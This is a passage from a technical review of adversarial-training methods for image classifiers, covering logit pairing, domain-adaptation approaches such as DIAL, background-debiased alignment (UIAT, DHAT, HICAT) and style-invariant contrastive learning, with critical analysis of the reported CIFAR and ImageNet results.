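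In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) then attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy a lot. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Plots showed that the loss surface around test images was bumpier than an ordinarily trained model's, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released.

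There was another gap in this test. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, pointed out that the classification loss of the released model used only natural images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended the mix. They trained their own networks and attacked them with more steps, larger steps and many random restarts. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the usual limit, they found the following for networks trained only on attacked images:

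- under a 10-step attack, pairing raised accuracy from 16.0% to 19.0%;
- under 400 steps with 100 restarts, the paired network scored 6.4% and the unpaired one 6.7%.

For networks trained on the mix, pairing kept some of its benefit under the stronger attack, with accuracy of 10.5%, compared with 7.3% without pairing. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that pairing may add a little robustness to adversarial training, but far less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

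A variant called clean logit pairing should have raised suspicion earlier. It trains a network to produce similar logits for two random natural images, which usually belong to different classes. Making the outputs for a 3 and a 7 similar teaches a network nothing about attacks, but Kannan and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the method produced high robustness on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. When Mosbach and colleagues trained such a network, its accuracy was 62.4% under the default attack but only 4.1% under their strongest.

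Similar outputs on weakly attacked images do not establish robustness. The pairing penalty uses only the attacked images that the training attack finds. A network can lower it either by giving stable outputs everywhere within the perturbation limit or through gradient obfuscation, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. Pairing can still produce real robustness. TRADES also compares predictions in pairs, and most of its robustness under PGD-20 remains under AutoAttack.

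### Natural and attacked images as two domains

The other approach borrows from domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from one distribution, the source, and has to work on another, the target. The source might be synthetic images with labels and the target real photographs without them. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained networks whose internal features do not reveal which domain an image came from. They relied on an earlier theorem that, leaving out terms that shrink as the data grow, bounds the error on the target:

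target error ≤ source error + divergence + β

The divergence measures how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart. One can estimate it as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the error rate of a classifier trained to distinguish them. The estimate is 2 if that classifier is never wrong and 0 if it is wrong half the time. The last term, β, is at least the lowest combined error any single classifier can achieve on the two domains.

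Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, treated natural images as the source domain and attacked images as the target domain. Their method, ATDA, trains on single-step attacks and adds three terms to the cross-entropy on both kinds of image. Two penalise differences between the domains in the mean and covariance of the logits. The third pulls each image's logits towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit, compared with training on the same single-step attack alone, ATDA raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 58.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.2% to 84.8%. Adding the same terms to training on PGD raised accuracy under PGD from 53.0% to 60.2% without lowering clean accuracy.

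ATDA did much worse in a later comparison. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (Levi, Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) reports that, with perturbations of up to 0.031, ATDA reached 40.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.52% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

### A domain classifier and a reversed gradient

Levi and colleagues let the network learn for itself which differences between the domains to remove. Their method, DIAL, gives natural images the domain label 0 and attacked images the domain label 1. A feature extractor F turns an image into features, which go to two classifiers. The label classifier predicts the class as usual, and the domain classifier D predicts whether the image is natural or attacked. With f(x) for the class probabilities, the loss for one image is

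CE(f(x), y) + λ · R − r · [ CE(D(F(x)), 0) + CE(D(F(x′)), 1) ]

In DIAL-CE, the robust term R is the cross-entropy on the attacked image. In DIAL-KL, it is the KL divergence between the predictions on the natural and attacked images, much as in TRADES. DIAL-CE uses the weights λ = 1 and r = 2, and DIAL-KL uses λ = 6 and r = 4.

The minus sign makes the feature extractor increase the domain loss, so that its features become useless for telling the domains apart. The domain classifier must still be trained to lower that loss, since otherwise the features would only have to fool a classifier that had not learned to distinguish the domains. A gradient reversal layer between the two achieves both at once. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number in the backward pass.

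Suppose increasing a feature slightly would lower the domain loss at a rate of 0.1, so the gradient is −0.1. With r at 2, the reversal layer passes +0.2 down to the feature extractor, which then reduces that feature. The domain classifier is above the layer and receives the ordinary gradient. If it gives the right domain a probability of 0.9 for both images, the domain loss is about 0.21. If that probability is 0.5 because the features don't distinguish the domains, the loss is about 1.39. Levi and colleagues start with a small reversal weight and increase it as the main objective converges.

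The justification for the method is a bound like the one above, which limits the error on attacked images partly by the discrepancy between the two distributions. But the bound concerns only one adversarial distribution. Training reduces the discrepancy for the images that a 10-step PGD attack produces, and a stronger attack produces different images. Also, a domain classifier that does no better than chance may be too weak to find a difference that a larger one would find. Tests are therefore still needed to establish any robustness.

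### What DIAL gains on CIFAR-10

Levi and colleagues used a WRN-34-10 network and a limit of 0.031. Their results table includes these accuracies, in per cent. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) extends adversarial training by perturbing the network's weights as well as the images.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 85.10 | 56.28 | 54.46 | 51.52 |
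| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.60 | 55.56 | 53.08 |
| DIAL-KL | 85.25 | 58.43 | 56.80 | 53.75 |
| DIAL-CE | 89.59 | 54.31 | 51.67 | 49.85 |
| TRADES with AWP | 85.36 | 59.27 | 59.12 | 56.17 |
| DIAL with AWP | 85.91 | 61.10 | 59.86 | 56.78 |

DIAL-KL is close to TRADES with a domain classifier added. It leads TRADES by 1.8 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.7 under AutoAttack, and the lead shrinks in the same way when both use AWP. Over three runs the standard deviations were below 0.2, so the remaining lead is probably not due to chance, but it may not come from the domain classifier. The clean and AutoAttack figures for TRADES exactly match those of the published model, so Levi and colleagues probably did not retrain it alongside their own networks, and other training differences could explain the 0.7 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DIAL-KL reached 51.0% under AutoAttack and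 TRADES reached 49.5%.

DIAL-CE gains 4.5 points of clean accuracy over the method of Mądry and colleagues but loses 1.7 points under AutoAttack. Levi and colleagues also tested DIAL-CE without its domain classifier, and they credit the classifier with 1.82 points of clean accuracy and 2.5 points under PGD-20, the only attack they used for this comparison. Without it, clean accuracy would be about 87.8%, still 2.7 points above the Mądry method. More than half of the clean gain therefore seems to come from training on natural images, which DIAL-CE does even without the domain classifier and the Mądry method does not.

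Levi and colleagues also tried attacks they had not used in training. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, DIAL-CE kept 80.51% accuracy, compared with 76.82% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. With an ℓ1 limit of 12, where the absolute changes to all colour values may sum to at most 12, the figures were 80.00% and 76.17%. These leads of just under four points are slightly smaller than DIAL-CE's lead on unmodified images. DIAL-KL, the better variant under AutoAttack, scored below the baseline on both attacks, at 76.05% and 74.84%.

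The same explanation fits the results on corrupted images. Levi and colleagues tested 18 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, noise and compression, and DIAL beat every other method on each. It classified 66.08% of images correctly in fog, compared with 60.22% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, and 83.76% with Gaussian noise, compared with 79.47%. Its average lead over that method across all 18 kinds is 4.4 points, almost exactly the lead that DIAL-CE, apparently the variant tested, has on clean images. A network that recognises more clean images will usually recognise more corrupted ones too, so these results are weak evidence that invariance to attacks carries over to other changes.

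### Matching features without mixing classes

A domain classifier that ignores labels can align only the marginal distribution of the features, meaning their distribution over all classes together. Suppose a single feature is +1 for every natural cat and −1 for every natural dog, cats and dogs are equally common, and an attack swaps the two values. In both domains, half the images are at +1 and half at −1, so the means and variances match and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But a label classifier that uses this feature to classify every natural image correctly will misclassify every attacked image.

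The bound accounts for this case through β. Any classifier that uses this feature gets an attacked image right exactly when it gets the natural version wrong, so its two error rates add up to 1. The divergence is zero, but β is at least 1, so the bound is vacuous. *Domain Confusion with Self Ensembling for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2018) describes the same problem in ordinary domain adaptation, where it is hard to avoid because the target images have no labels. Song and colleagues added their third term for this reason.

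Adversarial training has an advantage here because every attacked image keeps the label of its original. A method can therefore align the domains class by class, as *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes. *Push Stricter to Decide Better* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives the domain classifier two outputs per class, such as "natural cat" and "attacked cat", for a total of 20 on CIFAR-10. The feature extractor then learns to make the features of attacked cats resemble those of natural cats specifically. In the example above, such a classifier would easily separate natural cats, at +1, from attacked cats, at −1.

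Under AutoAttack, Yin and colleagues report 52.13% on CIFAR-10 with the class-by-class version and 49.85% with a plain domain classifier, and 27.87% and 23.51% on CIFAR-100. These results seem to favor conditioning on the label, but the comparison may be unfair. Several of the figures for the plain version are identical to those of DIAL-CE, and Levi and colleagues had used a smaller network on CIFAR-100 than Yin and colleagues did. Yin and colleagues' other baselines are also weak. They report 46.17% for TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about seven points below the published model, which also beats their own method.

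Matching the features of each image to those of its attacked version is stricter still. If every pair matches, the feature distributions also match, both within each class and over all classes together, but the distributions can match even when the pairs don't. In the cat-and-dog example, the features in every pair are 2 apart, so a penalty on that distance would be large. CausalAdv instead conditions on an estimate of style, and its four-term loss ties both images to the label without comparing them directly.

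DIAL's other loss terms provide some of this protection, because the cross-entropy on attacked images, or the KL divergence between paired predictions, would be very high if the classes had swapped places. The domain classifier therefore has less to add, which is consistent with its small gains under AutoAttack.

### When invariance and classification conflict

Every method above could minimize its alignment term by giving all images the same features, but then it couldn't classify them. The classification loss prevents this, so the two terms may conflict. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) examined this conflict in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, using a simple loss that sums cross-entropy on the natural image, cross-entropy on the attacked image, and a distance between their features z and z′.

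Two losses conflict at a given set of weights if their gradients have a negative dot product, which means that a small gradient step to reduce one loss increases the other. Waseda and colleagues found such conflicts for more than 40% of the network's parameters, but two unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time. The overall similarity between the gradients was also close to zero, which suggests that reducing one loss mostly had little effect on the other.

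A second experiment gives clearer evidence. An ordinary distance penalty pulls the natural features z and the attacked features z′ towards each other. If one feature is 1.0 on the natural image and 0.2 on the attacked one, both values move towards the middle. Waseda and colleagues separated the two movements with a stop-gradient, which treats one of the values as a constant during the update. Moving only z towards z′ conflicted strongly with classification, whereas moving only z′ towards z removed most of the conflict. That makes sense, since the attack has pushed z′ towards a wrong class and pulling z towards it damages good features.

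Waseda and colleagues also describe a problem with batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch, and keep running averages of both for use at test time. If a feature averages 0 on natural images and 2 on attacked ones, an evenly mixed batch gives an average of 1, which suits neither. Waseda and colleagues therefore gave natural images their own normalisation layers during training and shared all other weights. At test time the network uses the layers for attacked images on every input, so attacked images don't need to be identified. This solution does not apply directly to networks without batch normalisation, such as most transformers.

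They tested the two changes separately and together on CIFAR-10.

| Change to the simple loss | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | WRN-34-10 clean | WRN-34-10 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93 | 46.50 | 86.25 | 41.17 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 86.60 | 42.04 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 | 87.13 | 47.31 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 88.27 | 47.98 |

Normalisation seems to matter more than the gradient conflict. On ResNet-18, the stop-gradient alone raised the similarity between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.3 points. On WRN-34-10, separate normalisation alone added 6.1 points without making the gradients more similar. Waseda and colleagues argue that the stop-gradient weakens the alignment, which lets natural and adversarial features drift further apart and so makes shared normalisation worse. The stop-gradient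 does help when normalisation is separate, mostly with clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, adding it to separate normalisation raised clean accuracy from 62.41% to 67.04% and left accuracy under AutoAttack about the same.

When Waseda and colleagues ran a trained network with the normalisation layers meant for natural images, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84% and accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. Every other weight was the same, so the difference came from the normalisation layers.

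The full method, AR-AT, also uses a small extra network to predict the natural features from the attacked ones, which makes training steadier. It aligns several late layers instead of one and automatically balances the two cross-entropy terms. On ResNet-18, it reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. On WRN-34-10, its clean accuracy was 90.89%, compared with 84.33% for TRADES, but its AutoAttack accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.77% compared with 51.75%. Averaging the weights during training raised AR-AT's AutoAttack accuracy to 54.03%, but the baselines did not use weight averaging. The main benefit of AR-AT is therefore higher clean accuracy at about the same robustness.

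The two remedies had a similar effect on TRADES itself. With the stop-gradient, separate normalisation and a cross-entropy term on attacked images, its clean accuracy on ResNet-18 rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 48.54% to 48.58%. This version performs about as well as LBGAT, which aligns the network's outputs on attacked images with those of a second network trained on natural images. Waseda and colleagues suggest that LBGAT works well because using two separate networks avoids both the conflict and the shared normalisation.

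They also measured the cosine similarity between the features of natural and attacked images, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The simple loss scored highest, at 0.9985, but its features separated the classes relatively poorly. TRADES scored 0.9693 and AR-AT 0.9450. The method of Mądry and colleagues, which has no alignment term, scored 0.9423, only slightly less than AR-AT, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.6 points lower. The slightly greater similarity of AR-AT's final features can therefore hardly explain why it is more robust than that baseline.

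## Aligning to targets with background evidence removed

The quality of the target limits how much alignment can help. TRADES uses the network's own prediction on the natural image, so if the network classifies a natural image of a cat as a dog, the alignment term also pulls its prediction on the attacked image towards "dog". Newer methods take their target from a slightly altered image that the network classifies more confidently. Two methods then subtract the background's contribution to that target. Background takes the place of style in these two methods, although neither derives its loss from a causal graph.

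### Inverse adversarial examples

Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, obtained a more confident target by running PGD in reverse. The steps lower the loss instead of raising it, which gives an inverse adversarial example, a nearby image x⁺ on which the network gives the true class a higher probability. On CIFAR-10, x⁺ may differ from the natural image by at most 4/255, half the limit for the attacked image x′. The training loss is

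CE(f(x′), y) + λ · KL( f(x⁺) ‖ f(x′) )

Computing x⁺ separately for every image takes almost as long as computing an attack. Dong and colleagues therefore learn one perturbation per class, add it to every image of that class, and update it with a single gradient step per batch. They also average the targets over earlier epochs to make them more stable. The full method is called universal inverse adversarial training (UIAT).

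On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, UIAT reached 85.01% clean accuracy and 49.11% under AutoAttack. TRADES reached 82.45% and 48.88%, and the method of Mądry and colleagues reached 83.80% and 47.68%. UIAT led TRADES by 2.4 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.2 under AutoAttack, so its main benefit on this dataset was clean accuracy. Its lead under AutoAttack was larger on CIFAR-100, where it reached 25.73% and TRADES reached 23.14%. When Dong and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations larger than the 8/255 used in training, TRADES was more robust than UIAT.

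If the network gave the true class a probability of 1 on x⁺, the KL term would equal the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and the whole loss would be Mądry's loss multiplied by 1 + λ. UIAT therefore differs from standard adversarial training only because its targets keep some uncertainty.

### Does the extra confidence come from the background?

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, used Grad-CAM, which maps the image regions that contribute most to a class score, to see where the extra confidence comes from. In an adversarially trained network, inverse perturbations strengthened the activation overall but moved it from the object to its surroundings, as if the network recognised a sheep by the grass around it.

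They also measured how much the maps overlapped with foreground and background on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. As the inverse perturbation grew, overlap with the background rose more in a UIAT network than in an ordinary adversarially trained one, and overlap with the foreground did not improve. However, they defined the foreground as the region with high class activation, not the region a person would outline. The measurement therefore shows only that activation spreads beyond its usual region, which may not match the object's outline.

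Zhang, Weng and colleagues' other evidence is that stronger inverse perturbations make UIAT overfit. When the limit for x⁺ rose from 4/255 to 12/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 52.07% to 50.85% on test images and rose from 61.45% to 65.28% on training images. They attribute this to reliance on backgrounds. But a larger limit also brings the targets closer to the plain labels, and adversarial training on plain labels is known to overfit. Their table also has a labelling problem, since its PGD-10 figures for test images match the clean accuracies in the main results.

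Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) provide more independent evidence in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. They tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks on objects pasted onto new backgrounds, taken from either the same class or a random one. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 attacks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than ordinarily trained networks did, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ attacks did. The evidence is therefore evenly split for ℓ∞ training, which UIAT and its successors use.

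Moayeri and colleagues also found that a spurious feature can make a network more robust. They tinted CIFAR-10 images slightly red or green so that the tint partly predicted the class, and kept the same relation in the test images. Accuracy under attack rose as this relation got stronger. Removing background evidence could therefore reduce robust accuracy on an ordinary test set, where backgrounds relate to labels as they do in training.

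### DHAT: subtracting all of the background

The method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues, debiased high-confidence adversarial training (DHAT), keeps inverse adversarial examples but corrects their logits. A Grad-CAM map of the natural image marks each pixel as foreground or background. DHAT sets the foreground pixels of x⁺ to zero and runs the network on what is left. If z⁺ stands for the logits on the whole of x⁺ and z_B for the logits on its background, the corrected target is

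z* = z⁺ − z_B

Suppose the logits for "sheep" and "dog" are (5, 2) on the whole image and (3, 1) on the grass alone. Subtracting the background logits gives a corrected target of (2, 1), and the probability of "sheep" falls from 0.95 to 0.73. If the background had favoured "dog", with logits of (1, 3), the target would be (4, −1) and the probability of "sheep" would rise to 0.99. Subtraction softens the target when the background agrees with the label and sharpens it when the background disagrees.

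The calculation assumes that the logits on the whole image are roughly the sum of a foreground part and a background part, which need not be true of deep networks. The blanked-out region may also reveal the object's outline, in which case z_B includes some evidence about the foreground.

DHAT adds two terms to the adversarial training loss, both with a weight of 1. The first is the KL divergence from the corrected target to the prediction on the attacked image, KL(softmax(z*) ‖ softmax(z′)), where softmax turns logits into probabilities and z′ stands for the logits on x′. The second is meant to make z⁺ and z_B point in different directions. It splits z⁺ into a part parallel to z_B and a remainder at right angles to it, and rewards a longer remainder:

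− ‖ z⁺ − (z⁺·z_B / ‖z_B‖²) z_B ‖

In the sheep example, (5, 2) is almost parallel to the background logits (3, 1), so the remainder has a length of only 0.32. If the background logits were (1, 3), the length would be 4.1. But the network could also double all of its logits, which would lengthen the remainder without changing the angle between the two vectors, and only the other loss terms discourage this.

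### Why some background is worth keeping

In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include all four DHAT authors, argue against subtracting all background evidence. When they removed the backgrounds from 50 images in each ImageNet class, accuracy fell sharply for some classes but fell little or even rose for others. Snow is good evidence for a snowplow, but the room around a sewing machine is weak evidence for one and may reduce accuracy.

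*Noise or Signal* (2020), an earlier study of ordinary classifiers, also found both effects. Networks needed the background to classify 35% of its benchmark correctly, and deliberately chosen backgrounds could make them misclassify up to 87.5% of images.

### HICAT: a gate for each image

High-confidence causally aligned training (HICAT), the method of Luo and colleagues, decides image by image how much background to subtract. Before adversarial training starts, it prepares a score in four steps:

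1. A pretrained ResNet-18 produces a Grad-CAM map of the image, and pixels with a value of at least 0.5 count as foreground.
2. Gaussian noise replaces the foreground, which leaves a background-only image x_B.
3. A second ResNet-18 gives the true class a probability p(x) on the whole image and p(x_B) on the background.
4. The two probabilities are turned into a background-bias score b(x).

With s⁺ for the amount by which p(x) exceeds p(x_B), or zero if it does not, and s⁻ for the amount by which p(x_B) exceeds p(x), or zero, the score is

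b(x) = (s⁺ − s⁻) / (s⁺ + s⁻ + ξ)

where ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Luo and colleagues read a positive score as a helpful or neutral background and a negative one as a misleading background. A third ResNet-18, g, learns to predict b(x) directly from the image, using 1,000 sampled images for CIFAR-10. All three networks then stay fixed while the classifier trains.

The prediction g(x) sets a gate w, and the gate sets how much of the background to subtract:

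w = (1 − g) / 2

z* = z⁺ − w · z_B

As in DHAT, a KL term aligns the prediction on the attacked image with z*. The orthogonality term remains but is multiplied by 1 − |g|, so it is strongest when the background's role is unclear. In the sheep example, with logits of (5, 2) on the whole image and (3, 1) on the grass, the gate works as follows.

| g | Gate w | Corrected target z* | Probability of "sheep" | Weight on orthogonality |
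|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | (3.5, 1.5) | 0.88 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | (5, 2) | 0.95 | 0 |

With g at −1, HICAT uses the same target as DHAT. With g at 1, it uses the uncorrected target.

The gate adds little training time. An epoch on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10 takes 0.176 GPU hours, compared with 0.173 for DHAT and 0.161 for TRADES. At test time the classifier runs without masks, gate or inverse examples. Because an attacker faces an ordinary network, AutoAttack is a fairer test here than it is for defences with extra parts.

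### What the background score measures

The problem with b(x) is that it depends almost entirely on whether the true class gets a higher probability on the whole image or on the background alone, and very little on the size of the difference. One of s⁺ and s⁻ is always zero, so b(x) is close to +1 or −1 unless the two probabilities are almost equal. For example, if the true class gets 0.90 on the whole image, the score is about +1 whether that class gets 0.10 or 0.80 on the background alone.

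The score also differs from the experiment that motivated it, since it hides the object and keeps the background, while the experiment removed the background and kept the object. Suppose the object alone would get a probability of 0.99, a distracting background lowers this to 0.60, and the background alone gets 0.05. The background has done harm, but the score is about +1 and the gate leaves the background in. A score of −1 requires the background alone to be better evidence for the right label than the whole image is. The score therefore does not identify misleading backgrounds, though a score of −1 may well identify images where the network relies on a shortcut.

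Hiding the object usually lowers confidence, so most scores should be positive. The fit of g supports this. Luo and colleagues report that its correlation with b is 0.89 and its mean squared error is 0.035. A predictor's mean squared error is at least (1 − r²) times the variance of its target, where r is the correlation between them, so the variance of b is at most about 0.17. If b takes only the values +1 and −1, at least 95% of the images must have the same value.

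If that value is +1, the gate is nearly closed for most images, and the weight on the orthogonality term is also small. HICAT would then subtract very little background for most images, and much of its advantage over DHAT could come from subtracting less overall rather than from choosing the right images.

### Results on three datasets

The main comparison uses WRN-28-10 throughout, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. The robust gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.

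| Dataset and measure | UIAT | DHAT | HICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.94 | 83.95 | 85.92 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 52.17 | 53.10 | 54.56 |
| CIFAR-10, robust gap | 7.92 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 57.65 | 59.14 | 62.38 |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 29.03 | 30.17 | 31.24 |
| CIFAR-100, robust gap | 11.70 | 4.24 | 3.12 |
| ImageNet, clean | 62.64 | 65.90 | 67.12 |
| ImageNet, AutoAttack | 40.18 | 41.70 | 42.85 |
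| ImageNet, robust gap | 14.68 | 9.53 | 8.72 |

HICAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.4 points higher than UIAT's on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points higher on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy is also higher on all three datasets, so it does not appear to trade clean accuracy for robustness. DHAT accounts for about two fifths of the CIFAR-10 gain and more than half of the ImageNet gain.

Luo and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on ImageNet, where HICAT reached 50.24% accuracy under AutoAttack and DHAT reached 48.91%. The caption for these results gives a perturbation limit of 8/255. It may be wrong, because the accuracies are higher than those of WRN-28-10 at half that limit.

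The main comparison includes five other methods, among them MART and AWP, but not TRADES or the method of Mądry and colleagues. The figures for UIAT and the other baselines are identical to those in the DHAT paper, so Luo and colleagues appear to have copied them instead of retraining those networks.

UIAT itself may be at a disadvantage. On ResNet-18, Zhang, Weng and colleagues list it at 78.03% clean accuracy and 48.35% under AutoAttack, while Dong and colleagues reported 85.01% and 49.11%. DHAT's 79.28% and 50.25% on the same network are 5.7 points below the original UIAT result in clean accuracy and 1.1 points above it under AutoAttack. This comparison is not matched either, because the training schedules differed, but whether DHAT improves clean accuracy can depend on which UIAT result is used as the baseline.

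### The ablations

To find out what the gate contributes, Luo and colleagues trained three versions of HICAT on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10.

| Background weight | Clean | AutoAttack | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, w = 0.5 | 83.51 | 52.99 | 4.85 |
| One weight per class | 84.62 | 53.73 | 3.22 |
| One weight per image | 85.92 | 54.56 | 2.86 |

The version with fixed weights is no better than DHAT, which subtracts everything and scores 53.10%. Class-wise weights add 0.7 points and image-wise weights another 0.8. This is the best evidence that the gate helps, but the versions differ in more than whether the weight varies by class or image. A fixed w of 0.5 also sets the weight on the orthogonality term to 1, and the learned weights may subtract much less on average. A run with every w fixed at the average of the learned values would test whether the gain comes from varying the weight or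 from its average value.

The learned score helps less on ResNet-18. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.18% to 49.81% when HICAT used only the KL term, and from 49.05% to 49.66% with only the orthogonality term. The same ablation appears to include a run with the score but neither term that uses it. That run reached 48.70%, half a point above the run with none of the three parts, although the score could not have affected its loss. Differences of about half a point may therefore be noise, and the tables give no standard deviations.

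On ResNet-18, the complete HICAT reached 79.28% clean accuracy, 57.21% under PGD-10 and 50.25% under AutoAttack. Zhang, Weng and colleagues had published the same figures for DHAT, so the published results show no gain in clean or robust accuracy from HICAT over DHAT on that network.

Some secondary tables contain other regularities. Separately from a comparison with networks trained on millions of generated images, Luo and colleagues trained eight methods with 50,000 additional generated images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack is exactly 2.50 points higher with WRN-28-10 than with ResNet-18 for seven of the eight methods, and 2.48 points higher for HICAT. In another table, all four methods have AutoAttack accuracies exactly 19.67 points higher on SVHN and 40.60 points higher on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The main table is a better basis for judging the methods than either of these.

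### How much depends on the masks

HICAT's masks come from an already robust ResNet-18 from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks. The DHAT paper describes its mask network only as a ResNet-18 "under simple training", and UIAT uses no masks. HICAT may therefore have benefited from adversarial training that the baselines did not have. The benefit could be small, because the robust network supplies only a map of where to look, not class predictions. Luo and colleagues do not report results for HICAT with masks from an ordinarily trained network or with random masks.

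Mask quality matters. Both papers replaced Grad-CAM with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network trained to outline objects, and repeated the CIFAR-10 test on WRN-28-10.

| Method | Masks | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHAT | Grad-CAM | 83.95 | 53.10 |
| HICAT | Grad-CAM | 85.92 | 54.56 |
| DHAT | SAM | 85.65 | 56.38 |
| HICAT | SAM | 87.42 | 56.10 |

Replacing Grad-CAM masks with SAM masks raised DHAT's accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.3 points, more than twice HICAT's lead over DHAT with Grad-CAM masks. With SAM masks, DHAT was slightly ahead under AutoAttack, while HICAT was still 1.8 points ahead in clean accuracy. The gate's advantage in robustness may therefore come partly from limiting the damage when a poor mask counts part of the object as background.

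## Penalising sensitivity to changes of style

DHAT and HICAT are designed to remove background evidence from a training target. A more direct way to make a network ignore style is to change an image's style and penalise any change in the network's response. The style change can be random, such as a crop or colour shift, or an adversary can choose the most damaging one. Both approaches have made networks more robust to changes of style, but the evidence that they also help against pixel attacks is much weaker.

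### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. It takes a batch of images and makes two random variants, or views, of each, for example by cropping the image and shifting its colours. The network turns every view into a feature vector z, and the loss falls as the network gets better at telling which two views come from the same image. For a view with features zᵢ whose partner has features zⱼ, the loss is

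−log [ exp( sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / t ) / Σₖ exp( sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / t ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The temperature t sets how sharply the loss separates similar views from dissimilar ones. Suppose t is 0.5 and a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the two views of another image. The partner's share of the sum is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.34.

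This pre-training produces features but does not teach the network to assign images to classes. Fine-tuning then adds a label layer and trains it on labelled images, sometimes together with the rest of the network.

### Augmentations as interventions on style

Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, gave contrastive learning a causal interpretation. They start from the same basic graph of content and style as CausalAdv and treat each data augmentation, a random change to an image, as an intervention that changes style but not content.

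Mitrovic and colleagues use proxy labels that make every image its own class, since pre-training has no real labels. Telling individual images apart is a refinement, or more fine-grained version, of the real task, much as identifying a dog's breed refines the task of telling dogs from cats. They prove that if style does not affect the predictions of a refinement, it does not affect the predictions of the coarser task either. The theorem guarantees invariance but not accuracy. A network that gave every image the same features would meet its condition, and only the contrastive loss rules this out.

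Their method, ReLIC, adds a penalty to the contrastive loss:

contrastive loss + α · KL( p_a ‖ p_b )

Each p is a list of probabilities, one for each image that might match the current one. The network computes p_a from one pair of augmentations and p_b from another. A follow-up, *Pushing the limits of self-supervised ResNets* (2022), describes the two parts of the loss as instance classification and invariant prediction.

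The penalty is stricter than the contrastive loss. Suppose that under one pair of augmentations the right image gets a probability of 0.80 and two wrong ones get 0.15 and 0.05, and that under another pair the two wrong images swap values. The contrastive loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the 0.80. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.11 because the change of style has changed which wrong image looks more similar.

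Mitrovic and colleagues note that choosing the augmentations implicitly decides what counts as style. If the augmentations convert images to greyscale, colour is treated as style, which would be a mistake for a classifier that has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

They tested the features on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with noise, blur and other corruptions, using mean corruption error, which weights each corruption by its difficulty. ReLIC scored 76.4 and SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, scored 87.5, although ReLIC's accuracy on clean images was only one point higher (70.3% compared with 69.3%). The penalty therefore seems to do more than improve general recognition. ReLIC's lead over BYOL, a method that trains without negative examples, was smaller (70.8 compared with 72.3). On ImageNet-R, which contains different renditions of the same classes, ReLIC's error was 77.4%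 and SimCLR's was 81.7%, but an ordinary supervised network did much better than either, at 63.9%.

None of these tests used adversarial attacks. ReLIC penalises sensitivity to random augmentations, which gives no reason to expect stability under worst-case small changes to the pixels.

### Adversarial contrastive learning and its causal graph

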